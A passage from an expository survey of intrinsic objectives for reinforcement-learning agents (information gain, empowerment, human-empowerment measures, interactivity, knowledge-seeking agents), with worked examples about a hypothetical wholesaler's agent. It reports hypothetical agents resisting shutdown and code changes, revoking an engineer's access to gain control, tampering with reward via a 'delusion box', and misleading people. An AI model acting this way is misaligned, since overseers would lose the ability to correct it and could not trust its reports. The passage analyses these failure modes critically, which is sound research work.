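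Learning progress is even easier to compute, because the agent needs only a record of its recent errors. In a version by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, the agent compares its average squared error in an earlier period with that in a later one. Rewarding any fall in error steers the agent away from tasks it has mastered and tasks on which it isn't improving. The periods are hard to choose, because luck can look like progress over a short period, and longer periods delay the signal.

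### Rewarding correct guesses instead

An agent can also be rewarded 1 for each correct guess about a hidden fact and 0 for each wrong one, instead of calculating its uncertainty. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, worked out how much this loses compared with calculating the uncertainty. One of their applications is a system that chooses which sensors to read to locate people in a shopping mall.

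Let $b_i$ be the agent's probability for the $i$th of $n$ possible answers. Its expected reward for guessing is the largest of these, $\max_i b_i$. Satsangi and colleagues subtract a constant from this reward, which does not affect any choice, and compare the result with the negative entropy of the agent's belief:

$$0 \le -H(b) - \left[\max_i b_i - \ln(e + n - 1)\right] \le \ln(e + n - 1) - 1.$$

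Here $H$ uses natural logarithms. The error is at most 0.31 for two possible answers, but it can reach 3.62 for 100, where the largest possible entropy is only 4.61. The bound is therefore weak when there are many possible answers.

Lever A shows that the substitute can miss useful information. After one head, the agent is 90% sure that A favours heads. A second head would raise this to 98.8%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of guessing the setting correctly after the second pull is still 90%. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore sees no value in the second pull, even though it would provide 0.211 bits of information on average. An agent that looks two steps ahead sees that a third pull could break the tie after a tail.

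Satsangi and colleagues also rely on supervision in advance, because they assume that someone has labelled a set of training observations with each person's true position. If the agent instead predicted its own next observation, it would have a label at every step, but it could score perfectly by pulling lever C forever.

### A comparison in changing conditions

Linke and colleagues tested which of these measures work when an agent must learn many predictions at once and the right answers keep changing. At each step, their agent chooses one of several targets, sees one noisy value, and adds $\alpha\delta$, the step size times the prediction error, to the single weight that serves as its estimate for that target. It learns which targets to choose using only an intrinsic reward. Linke and colleagues judged the agent by its average error on all the targets, including those it was not watching,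 but the agent never sees this error.

The first problem has four targets and lasts 50,000 steps. Two targets are pure noise around a fixed average, one is constant and one drifts. These three kinds of target resemble lever B, lever C and the version of lever A whose bias flips. A good agent samples all four, quickly drops the constant one, drops the noisy ones once it knows their averages, and then mostly watches the drifting one. In the second problem, the targets swap behaviour without warning after 50,000 steps, leaving two that drift. The third has eight targets, one of which occasionally jumps by about ten units.

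Linke and colleagues compared 14 rewards. Some measure the size of the error, some measure how much it falls, and others measure the change in the agent's estimates or in its uncertainty about them. They tested more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, with 200 runs of each.

They also compared a learner with a fixed step size to one they call introspective, which uses a method named Autostep to adjust the step size for each target. Autostep raises the step size when errors keep pointing the same way and lowers it when they alternate. The table gives results for the first problem, with the overall error for the introspective learner in the last column.

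| Reward | Fixed step size | Introspective learner | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Watches noise | Watches noise | 0.292 |
| Change in average squared error | Watches the drifting target, at one setting only | Watches all targets about equally | 0.124 |
| Change in the variance of the estimates | Watches the drifting target | Watches the drifting target | 0.110 |
| Smoothed error divided by its usual spread | Watches the drifting target | Watches the drifting target | 0.109 |
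| Change in the weights | Watches noise | Watches the drifting target | 0.108 |

The change in the weights is $\alpha|\delta|$, the step size times the absolute error. Using it as a reward requires an introspective learner, one that adjusts its own step sizes. With a step size fixed at 0.5, the estimate for a noisy target keeps moving by about 0.46 per sample. The estimate for the drifting target moves by only about 0.15 if the agent samples it at every step, so the agent prefers the noisy target. If the learner cuts the step size for the noisy target to 0.01, that target's reward falls to about 0.008 and the agent prefers the drifting one. The constant target stops giving reward because its error goes to zero.

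Learning progress does poorly here because an agent that tracks a moving target may never reduce its error. It has to keep learning to stop the error from growing. If the wholesaler's prices change every week and the agent keeps up with them, its error might stay the same all year. Its learning progress would then be zero, even though it learned something useful every week.

In the eight-target problem, rewarding the agent for the change in the weights led to faster learning and a lower final error than any other reward tested. An approximate Bayesian surprise reward did worse than choosing targets at random, because the agent came to watch the jumping target almost all the time. Linke and colleagues attribute this to the approximation's assumption that every target follows a bell curve.

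They conclude that designers should concentrate on better learners and use simple rewards. Their evidence supports this for small problems, where each target has one weight and learning about one target gives no information about the others. They say it is not yet possible to know whether the approach would work well in much larger systems. They also used the true error to choose each reward's settings, and a designer can calculate that error in a simulation but not for the wholesaler's agent. This matters less when the reward is the change in the weights, which has no settings of its own and worked at every Autostep setting they show.

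### When information and reward nearly coincide

The Alberta study judged agents by the accuracy of their predictions. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much reward an information-seeking agent collects. Its simulated forager has to work out which of two patches is more likely to hold food. At each step, the forager can gather another clue or choose a patch, and the better patch may change after each choice.

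Barendregt and colleagues compared an agent that plans to maximize reward with one that plans to maximize information about which patch is better. Both start with the same correct model of the task. The information-seeking agent still chooses patches, because once it is nearly certain which is better, it learns little from more clues, while a choice brings feedback and may give it a new situation to learn about.

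The reward-seeker collected slightly more reward on average, but the information-seeker's rewards were more consistent, including when Barendregt and colleagues altered the environment or the agents' models. A wholesaler that fears a ruinous year might accept that trade. But these agents could learn only where the food was, so almost everything they learned helped them eat. Most of what the wholesaler's agent could learn would not help the company succeed.

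### What the agent might study instead

Rewarding information gain stops an agent from seeking fresh noise, but not from seeking useless facts. Suppose the wholesaler's archive holds 100,000 old tracking numbers, each with ten random digits. The digits never change, so the agent can learn them, and each number gives it 33 bits the first time it reads it. Finding out whether the returns policy has changed gives at most 1 bit. An agent that pursued information gain well would therefore read the archive before checking the policy.

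Compression progress avoids this problem if it counts the length of the model, because memorising random digits takes as much space as it saves. But it would still reward learning patterns that nobody needs, such as the routes of a courier's vans. The designer could instead list the facts that matter, as Barendregt and colleagues did when they measured information about the better patch. But a list written in January would leave out the part numbers that arrive with the competitor's customers in September.

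An overconfident agent has the opposite problem, because it underestimates how much it could learn. If it is 99% sure that lever A favours heads when A really favours tails, it expects only 0.025 bits from the next pull, so it may spend its time elsewhere and never discover the mistake. If it is certain that nobody will rename the tables, it expects to learn nothing by checking their names. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its models make the same wrong prediction.

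The designer can guard against overconfidence by making the agent assume that anything might change, but this has a drawback too. If the agent wrongly believes that a fixed lever may flip with probability 0.05, it will expect at least 0.115 bits of information from every pull and keep checking the lever forever. The wholesaler's agent could similarly spend much of its day confirming facts that have not changed for years.

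An agent that forgets can keep gaining information by relearning the same facts. Suppose there are two levers like A, both with fixed settings, and the agent can remember what it has learned about only one of them. If it alternates between the levers, it forgets each before it returns, so every pull yields 0.531 bits. If it stays with one, successive pulls yield 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits on average, and less after that. An agent that maximised its measured gain would alternate forever, and would never be more than 90% sure of either setting.

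The designer could subtract points whenever the agent's uncertainty rises, so that the agent loses as many points by forgetting a fact as it gains by relearning it. But uncertainty also rises when the world may have changed, so this rule would cancel the reward for checking the returns policy again in July. To distinguish forgetting from a change in the world, the agent could keep a copy of its earlier model and test both versions on new observations. If the old model still predicts well where the new one fails, the agent has forgotten something and should get no points for learning it again.

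## Control and continued adaptation as the objective

An information-seeking agent would keep reading the archive of tracking numbers, but an agent rewarded for control would have no reason to, because it can't change the numbers and learning them gives it no new way to act.

### How empowerment measures control

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced an objective of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat the agent's actions and its later sensor readings as the two ends of a communication channel, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

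$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)}\left[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ the action, $S'$ the next state, and $p(a)$ the probability of choosing action $a$. The first entropy measures how varied the next states are, and the second measures how uncertain the next state remains once the action is known. Expected information gain has the same form, with the unknown true model in place of the action.

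Suppose an agent has four actions, each leading to a different room. If it chooses them equally often, the resulting room has an entropy of 2 bits and is completely determined by the action, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same room, the agent can reach only three rooms. Choosing the four actions equally often would then give 1.5 bits, because one room would come up half the time. Making the three rooms equally likely gives the maximum, $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. In a locked room, all four actions leave the agent where it is, so its empowerment is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general rule that capacity is zero wherever every action leads to the same next state.

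Noise reduces control. An agent with two buttons has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons always work, but only 0.53 bits if each does the opposite of its label 10% of the time. A television showing static therefore gives the agent no empowerment, even with a remote control that switches to a random channel. But a remote control that can select any of 64 channels gives 6 bits, so television could still hold this agent's attention.

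The probabilities $p(a)$ are used only to score a state. As Salge and colleagues point out, they differ from the probabilities with which an empowerment-driven agent acts, since the agent acts to reach states with high scores. On the three-lever machine, no pull changes what the agent can do next, so an agent that knows how someone set lever A is indifferent between the levers, but one that doesn't know has a reason to find out. At first it can only choose between a certain head from lever C and an unpredictable result from A or B, which gives it an empowerment of 0.32 bits. If A turns out to favour tails, the agent can produce either result fairly reliably, and its empowerment rises to 0.76 bits. If A favours heads, its empowerment stays at 0.32 bits. An agent that plans ahead will therefore pull A until it knows the setting, and has no preference after that.

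The designer also has to decide which results count. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence adds to empowerment only if the agent can observe it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) goes further by using a chosen sensor to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the wholesaler's agent sees the order database but not the warehouse, its empowerment would include control over what the database records but not over what leaves the warehouse.

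Calculating the capacity takes a lot of computation, especially over several steps, because the agent has to consider whole sequences of actions. With four possible actions at each step, there are 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences. Researchers usually approximate the capacity with neural networks or simpler substitutes.

### Preparing for unknown tasks, and taking control from others

The main argument for empowerment is that it prepares an agent for tasks nobody has set yet. Suppose the wholesaler will ask for one of four results in December, each equally likely. An agent that can produce all four will certainly succeed, one that can produce three has a 75% chance, and one that can produce only one has a 25% chance. The agent can work all year on increasing the number of results it can produce without knowing which one the wholesaler will want.

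Empowerment also gives the agent a reason to avoid irreversible harm, a problem that long-run average reward handled badly. If the agent deletes the only copy of the order table, it can no longer achieve any result that depends on that table. If it has a backup, it can delete the table and still restore it later. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore make the backup without being told to, provided it looks far enough ahead.

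But empowerment gives all distinguishable results equal weight. If the agent's sensors can tell 1,000 wordings of an apology apart, being able to choose among them counts as about 10 bits, while being able to decide whether to issue a refund counts as 1 bit.

The more serious objection is that an agent rewarded for empowerment would seek power directly. Empowerment is useful because it helps an agent towards almost any final goal, and *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) connects it with instrumentally convergent goals, which share this property. The paper's example is efficient energy transport, which any society would want whatever else it valued. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the same idea to explain why agents with very different goals might all seek power.

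Suppose the wholesaler's agent can leave a price as it is or change it, and an engineer reverses half of its changes. Leaving the price always gives the old price, and changing it gives the new one half the time, so the agent has 0.32 bits of control. Revoking the engineer's access would raise this to 1 bit, and the agent would gain the same 0.68 bits even if all her corrections were right. It would also try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because an inactive agent controls nothing.

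Some control, such as that gained from a backup, comes at no one's expense. But the formula gives the agent the same credit for a bit of control it creates as for a bit it takes from the engineer.

### Maximising people's empowerment

Several researchers have proposed that an assistant should maximise the empowerment of the people around it instead of its own. In the pricing example, the assistant would then have a reason to protect the engineer's access. It would also need no feedback, because it would try to give people more options without needing to learn which ones they want.

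Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried this with a substitute for channel capacity that is easier to compute. According to Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the substitute is the variance of the states a person would reach by acting at random. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead trained a network to estimate empowerment from learned representations of future states. They compared the two methods on a grid where an assistant can help a person past obstacles. On the easiest version, both methods reached similar rewards, but the newer one learned more slowly. On the harder versions, the newer method did much better, while *AvE* did worse than an assistant acting at random.

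A person's channel capacity can still be a poor guide to what the person can achieve. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three steps. The assistant can make either the goals or a board of seven switches respond to the person. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options per step and a capacity of 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories and a capacity of only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment, measured as channel capacity, therefore provides the switches, and the person can't reach any goal.

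That example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations with no useless switches, so every result was a possible goal. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a measure based on goal attainment, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Channel capacity is thus only a rough stand-in for useful power, even in situations not designed to make it fail.

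Heitzig and Potham measure goal attainment directly. If $V(g)$ is the probability that a person would reach goal $g$ by pursuing it, the person's power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2.$$

Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25)$, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham chose an exponent of 2, which favours results that people can rely on.

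The assistant combines several people's power by adding up $-2^{-W}$ over all of them. This rule protects a person's last choice between two options. For example, two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If the assistant removes one person's last choice, that person alone contributes −1, so the total falls below −1 however much power the other person gains. A further adjustment discourages the assistant from trading present power against future power.

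In a small test, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The measure can also account for human error. Suppose a person facing $k$ options picks the intended one with probability $20/(19+k)$. With 19 options the person has 2.4 bits of power, but with 100 options only 1.5, because mistakes outweigh the extra choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the best number of options for this kind of error and contrast it with channel capacity, which would favour as many options as possible. They also find a reason for the assistant to ask for confirmation. In their model, where a person chooses wrongly 10% of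 the time and each step of delay lowers the value of a result by 1%, one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. They expect their robot to leave a pause button working in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Both behaviours follow from the robot's estimate of human power, so an error in that estimate could lead it to resist the person trying to correct the error.

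The agent also has to know who the people are and what they could do. The wholesaler's agent deals with customers, staff, couriers and perhaps purchasing software that writes like a person. If its model includes only the customers, it could increase their power by accepting every return at any time, without considering the burden on staff. Heitzig and Potham concede that it may become difficult to identify who counts as human, and that a convenient but inaccurate world model could lead to wishful thinking. If the agent left someone out, nobody would tell it during a year without feedback.

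### Control over the agent's own knowledge

Zhou and colleagues apply the control objective to the agent itself rather than to its surroundings. In their example from the game *Minecraft*, an agent that seeks control of its surroundings might build a fortress suited to a forest, but the fortress would be useless once the agent moved to a desert. An agent that had learned about building methods and materials could make a new shelter from whatever it found.

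They call their objective representational empowerment. The agent keeps a library $Z$ of skills or other knowledge and can apply a sequence of editing operations $\omega$, such as combining two programs or changing a parameter, to get a new library $Z'$. The objective is the capacity of the channel from edits to libraries:

$$\max_{p(\omega)} I(Z'; \omega \mid Z) = \max_{p(\omega)}\left[H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid Z, \omega)\right].$$

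One part of the agent, the curator, maintains a library that it can edit in many predictable ways. Another part, the executor, adapts the library to each new task.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with three small libraries of programs for writing melodies.

| Library | Variety of possible edits | Unpredictability | Representational empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up; move down | 2.59 bits | 0 | 2.59 bits |
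| Move in a chosen direction; repeat | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Neural melody generator; repeat | 4.39 | 0.75 bits | 3.64 |

The second library is best because its general "move" program can become more kinds of melody than separate programs for up and down can. The neural generator offers more variety, but many edits to it have unpredictable effects.

The proposal comes with an illustration but no experiment. Zhou and colleagues estimated the numbers of distinct libraries by hand and acknowledge that the measure depends on the available edits and on how the agent judges whether two libraries differ. The melody-writing agent also gets a reward for matching a target melody, and a new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful on a task. The wholesaler's agent would need some other test of usefulness, or it might fill its library with scripts that are easy to modify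 but that nobody needs.

### Rewarding behaviour that requires learning

An agent that has gained all the control it can in a fixed world has no further reason to learn. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) proposes an objective that requires the agent to keep learning. The paper treats the agent as a finite machine running inside a much larger computation, which is its environment. The agent is therefore always smaller than its world, however many resources its designer adds.

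Their objective, interactivity, measures how much more predictable an agent's future behaviour becomes when its past is taken into account. Behaviour here means the sequence of observations and actions, $b$. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops, and $K(x \mid y)$ is its length when the program also receives $y$, the interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

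Suppose the behaviour is a string of zeros and ones and the horizon is 1,000 steps.

| Next 1,000 symbols | Shortest program | Shortest program given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A few bits | A few bits | Near 0 |
| New coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | Near 0 |
| A repeat of the last 1,000 coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | About 1,000 bits |

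High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but follows from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the maximum interactivity grows with the agent's capacity. However, the last row shows that an agent with enough memory could score well by repeating the same random sequence forever.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so they replace program length with the agent's own prediction error. They compare a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with one that goes on learning:

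$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T = \sum_{k} \left[\delta_k^2(\text{frozen}) - \delta_k^2(\text{learning})\right],$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error at step $k$. This version would not reward recitation for long, because a predictor that had learned the sequence could go on predicting it while frozen.

Suppose a price starts at 0 and rises by 1 each day. Over the first three days, a frozen predictor that keeps forecasting 0 has squared errors of 1, 4 and 9, while a learning predictor that always forecasts yesterday's price has squared errors of 1, 1 and 1. The interactivity is $14 - 3 = 11$, whereas learning progress would be zero because the learning predictor's error never falls. If the agent's predictor has itself stopped learning, both copies make the same errors and interactivity is 0.

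The algorithm has three steps:

1. The agent learns to predict its own future observations and actions. The prediction is a discounted sum over future steps, and the agent corrects it after each step in the same way as a value function.
2. The agent uses a model to simulate its next several steps, and adds up the errors of the frozen and learning predictors along the way.
3. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the difference. To do this it has to work out how a change in its actions would alter the predictor's later updates, which takes a lot of computation.

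The policy thus looks for experience that the agent can't predict yet but could learn to predict as it goes.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that, in this version, an agent that seeks interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have. If the predictor stops learning, interactivity immediately drops to zero. If only the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour settles into a fixed pattern. The predictor can learn that pattern completely, after which a frozen copy of the predictor does as well as the one still learning. This second argument seems weaker in an environment that keeps changing by itself, where an agent with a fixed policy might still have new things to learn.

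The objective rewards the agent for the difference that learning makes, so an agent that stops learning loses that reward. The theorem doesn't show that continued learning is useful for anything else.

### An agent that observes only itself

In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, since it has no outside world. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent's policy uses the last action to produce the next one. A linear predictor forecasts these actions, and the policy is trained to choose actions that the predictor can forecast over the next ten steps if it keeps learning but not if it is frozen.

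Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. The first used ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The second was a deep linear network, whose layers have no such nonlinearity, so together they compute a single linear function. The ReLU networks soon lost their interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained theirs by producing a wave that kept changing. A fixed linear function could predict the wave briefly, but only a changing one could predict it for longer. Widening the layers helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot, because a deeper network could change its linear function faster.

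The networks had at most four layers, but calculating over ten steps made them behave in training like 40-layer networks. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the difference between the two kinds.

A learnable wave of actions doesn't seem useful to anyone. If the wholesaler's agent pursued interactivity well, it might itself rename the order tables every few days, in a pattern it could learn but that was complicated enough to keep it learning. Its score would stay high all year, but the staff would have trouble finding orders.

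Lewandowski and colleagues defend the task mainly as a test of whether a learning algorithm can keep adapting. The test requires no data or specially designed environment. They also suggest adding interactivity to an ordinary reward to encourage exploration. They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward.

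The first use seems reasonable, but their own results make the last claim doubtful. Suppose the wholesaler offers free delivery on a large order or a first order, but not on an order that is both. A small ReLU network can use those two facts to separate the orders that qualify from the rest, but a linear network cannot, however many layers it has. So the linear network, which sustained interactivity better, cannot represent a simple rule that the ReLU network could learn. Even an agent with the capacity to do something useful would need another objective to make it do so.

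### Loss of plasticity

The collapse of the ReLU networks resembles a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which standard networks tend to become less able to learn new things after long training. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues documented this in *Nature* in 2024. In one test, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. With some settings, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's.

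Loss of plasticity makes it hard for a network to learn new tasks, which is different from forgetting how to do old ones. One cause is that units stop responding. Suppose a ReLU unit multiplies its input by 2 and subtracts 5, and its inputs always lie between 0 and 1. The result is always negative, so the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights wouldn't change the output, so ordinary training leaves the unit as it is. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew large and that the units in a layer came to represent fewer distinct features.

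Their main remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values during training. Networks trained this way kept learning through the whole sequence. Penalising large weights also helped, though less reliably. In later work, Lewandowski and other colleagues train networks so that the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input stays close to one, as it is at the start of training. Another of their methods uses sine and cosine units, which combine some of the stability of linear networks with the ability to learn more complicated functions. These remedies help a network keep learning but don't determine what it should learn.

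Every objective considered so far depends on plasticity. When the wholesaler's engineer renames the tables, an agent with a good reward may collect less of it and be unable to adapt. A surprise-seeking agent may keep returning to something learnable, as it would to static, because its network can no longer learn it. An agent rewarded for changes in its weights may turn away from the same thing, because, judged by those changes, a network that can't learn looks much like one with nothing left to learn. To tell the two cases apart, the agent could train a fresh network on its recent data. If the fresh network soon predicts better than the old one, there was something to learn and the old network had lost the ability to learn it.

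In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), David Abel and colleagues use the word plasticity more broadly, to mean how much an agent's observations influence its actions. By this definition even a thermostat has some plasticity, although it learns nothing. Empowerment is the influence in the opposite direction, from actions to observations, and they prove that the two are in tension.

Suppose the agent and its environment each produce one bit per step. If the environment tosses a coin and the agent copies the result, the agent's plasticity is 1 bit per step and its influence on the environment is zero. If the agent tosses the coin and the environment copies it, the agent's plasticity is zero and its influence is 1 bit per step. Both can't be 1, because an agent that only copies the environment produces nothing new for the environment to copy. An agent that maximized its control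 would therefore have to stop responding to what it observed, including any objection from the people it affected. An agent well below that limit could increase both its control and its responsiveness.

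## Whether to replace reward or add to it

An agent can gain knowledge and control all year without helping the wholesaler, so a designer might use them only as additions to reward. But reward also has a weakness when nobody corrects the agent, and some researchers have argued for dropping it.

### The case for replacing reward

An agent that pursues reward has a reason to take over whatever supplies the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call this incentive dangerous because the agent may seek power of any kind to intervene in the supply. On a small scale, the wholesaler's agent could edit the table that records completed orders.

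An agent that seeks only knowledge has no supply of reward to seize. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents its agent as completely autonomous because it needs neither a teacher nor arbitrary rewards. Aslanides adds that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen which worlds the agent considers and how probable each is at the start. The wholesaler would not have to decide how many late deliveries are as bad as one leaked record. The agent would also never have to choose between exploring and collecting reward.

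### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* tested this idea with a thought experiment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to a device called the delusion box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. An agent that could edit the script between the order database and its inputs would be in much the same position.

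Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all of them ideal planners that no computer could run exactly.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

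$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that averages 0.6, this is about 71%.

The goal-seeking agent gets a score of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with each step of delay. It uses the box to forge those observations when that is quicker than doing the work. If the forgery takes one step and the work takes four, the agent tries to use the box whenever it thinks the probability that the box exists is more than one in eight.

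The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each correct forecast, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and never observes the world again.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Once it knows that it has a delusion box, it has a reason not to use it, because it can learn about the world beyond the box from real observations but not from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

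Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and it shows only that this agent will not use the box consistently. They expect a version that must learn about its environment to behave similarly.

Aslanides demonstrated the first case in a small maze. A reward-seeking agent was looking for a dispenser when a special tile came within its planning range of six steps. Stepping on the tile would change the agent so that everything it perceived carried the highest reward. The agent gave up its search, went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

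Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. With a delusion box, the reward-seeker already has all the reward it can get, and only a change to its code can take that away, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The goal-seeker might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats so that it can use its box safely. The prediction-seeker needs information about the world to stay alive, but each new piece of information risks a wrong forecast.

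Survival alone doesn't satisfy the knowledge-seeker's objective, but the agent must still prevent changes to its code to keep learning. An engineer installing a new version would therefore threaten all four agents. Replacing reward with knowledge removes the incentive to fake observations, but the agent still has reason to resist correction.

### Whether approximate knowledge-seekers are immune

Ring and Orseau's formula rewards their knowledge-seeking agent for improbable observations, which makes the agent an entropy-seeker. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent may be immune to the delusion box only because the box can't produce random observations. If the box could generate coin flips, the agent could collect 1 bit of surprise at every step without observing the world.

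*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an information-seeking agent that avoids this weakness by ignoring noise. But this agent is also ideal, so it can work out what any program it writes will do.

Suppose an agent programs the box to imitate the unknown lever A, and the program takes the lever's setting from the digits of a long calculation. An ideal agent would do the calculation and learn nothing from the imitation. A practical agent often can't do the calculation. It would then treat each restart of the program as a new lever, and the first pull of every new lever would seem to yield 0.531 bits. The second pull of the real lever yields only 0.211 bits, so this agent would switch to the box after one real pull and stay there.

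Measures of learning that take less compute have similar flaws. The box can raise the disagreement in an ensemble by showing it patterns unlike any in its training data. If the agent is rewarded for changes in its weights, the box can keep producing reward by showing a number that drifts forever. If learning progress counts every fall in error but not the rises, the box can produce reward by alternating between static and a blank screen. With a squared error of 0.25 on the static and zero on the blank screen, the agent earns 0.25 each time the screen goes blank.

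The immunity therefore depends on how well the agent understands its own influence, and most practical measures of information gain leave out that understanding to save computation. The wholesaler's agent could fill a test copy of the order database with invented orders and spend the year learning their patterns. The designer could exclude any data the agent can write from scoring, but that requires a list of those data, which would go out of date whenever the agent's permissions changed.

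### What a curious agent would owe to people

Even if an agent measured information gain perfectly, maximizing it would give the agent no reason to avoid harming people, because the formula includes only the agent's beliefs and observations, not people's interests. Suppose the agent can't tell which of 1,000 customers would complain about a wrongly cancelled order and which would leave quietly. If each customer is equally likely to do either, and their responses are independent, cancelling all their orders yields 1,000 bits of information, while answering their questions correctly might yield almost none.

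Elon Musk suggested in 2023 that curiosity would itself protect people. Discussing his new AI company, xAI, he said a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because people are interesting, just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to follow a moral code might flip to the opposite one.

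In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander admired the plan's goal but argued that finding people interesting is no reason to treat them well. Scientists are interested in fruit flies, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or find it more efficient to scan everyone and study simulations. It might also learn all it wanted to know about human happiness and move on to something else.

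Information gain runs out in a fixed world, which partly supports this last point. Musk could answer that people keep changing, so the agent can keep learning from them long after it has learned all it can from a moon rock. This gives the agent a reason to keep people around, but not necessarily to keep them well, because a population in distress also changes.

Alexander's other objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Trainers can reward actions that look curious, but the AI may learn a related goal that fits the same training. For instance, it might want to know where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. He also suggested that an AI might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex. That would be true of an agent that sought entropy, but not of one that sought information gain.

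The same thing can happen in a more ordinary case than the atoms example. Suppose the designer scores the wholesaler's agent by how much it reduces its uncertainty about next week's orders, and each of ten customers is equally likely to order or not. The agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and can remove them all at once by closing the ten accounts.

*maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that curiosity is about as hard to instil as good values, so aiming for it saves no work. Alexander also noted that someone can tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI that was curious above all would not obey an order to stop. Obedience only has this advantage when somebody is present to give the order, and the wholesaler's agent has nobody to do that until December.

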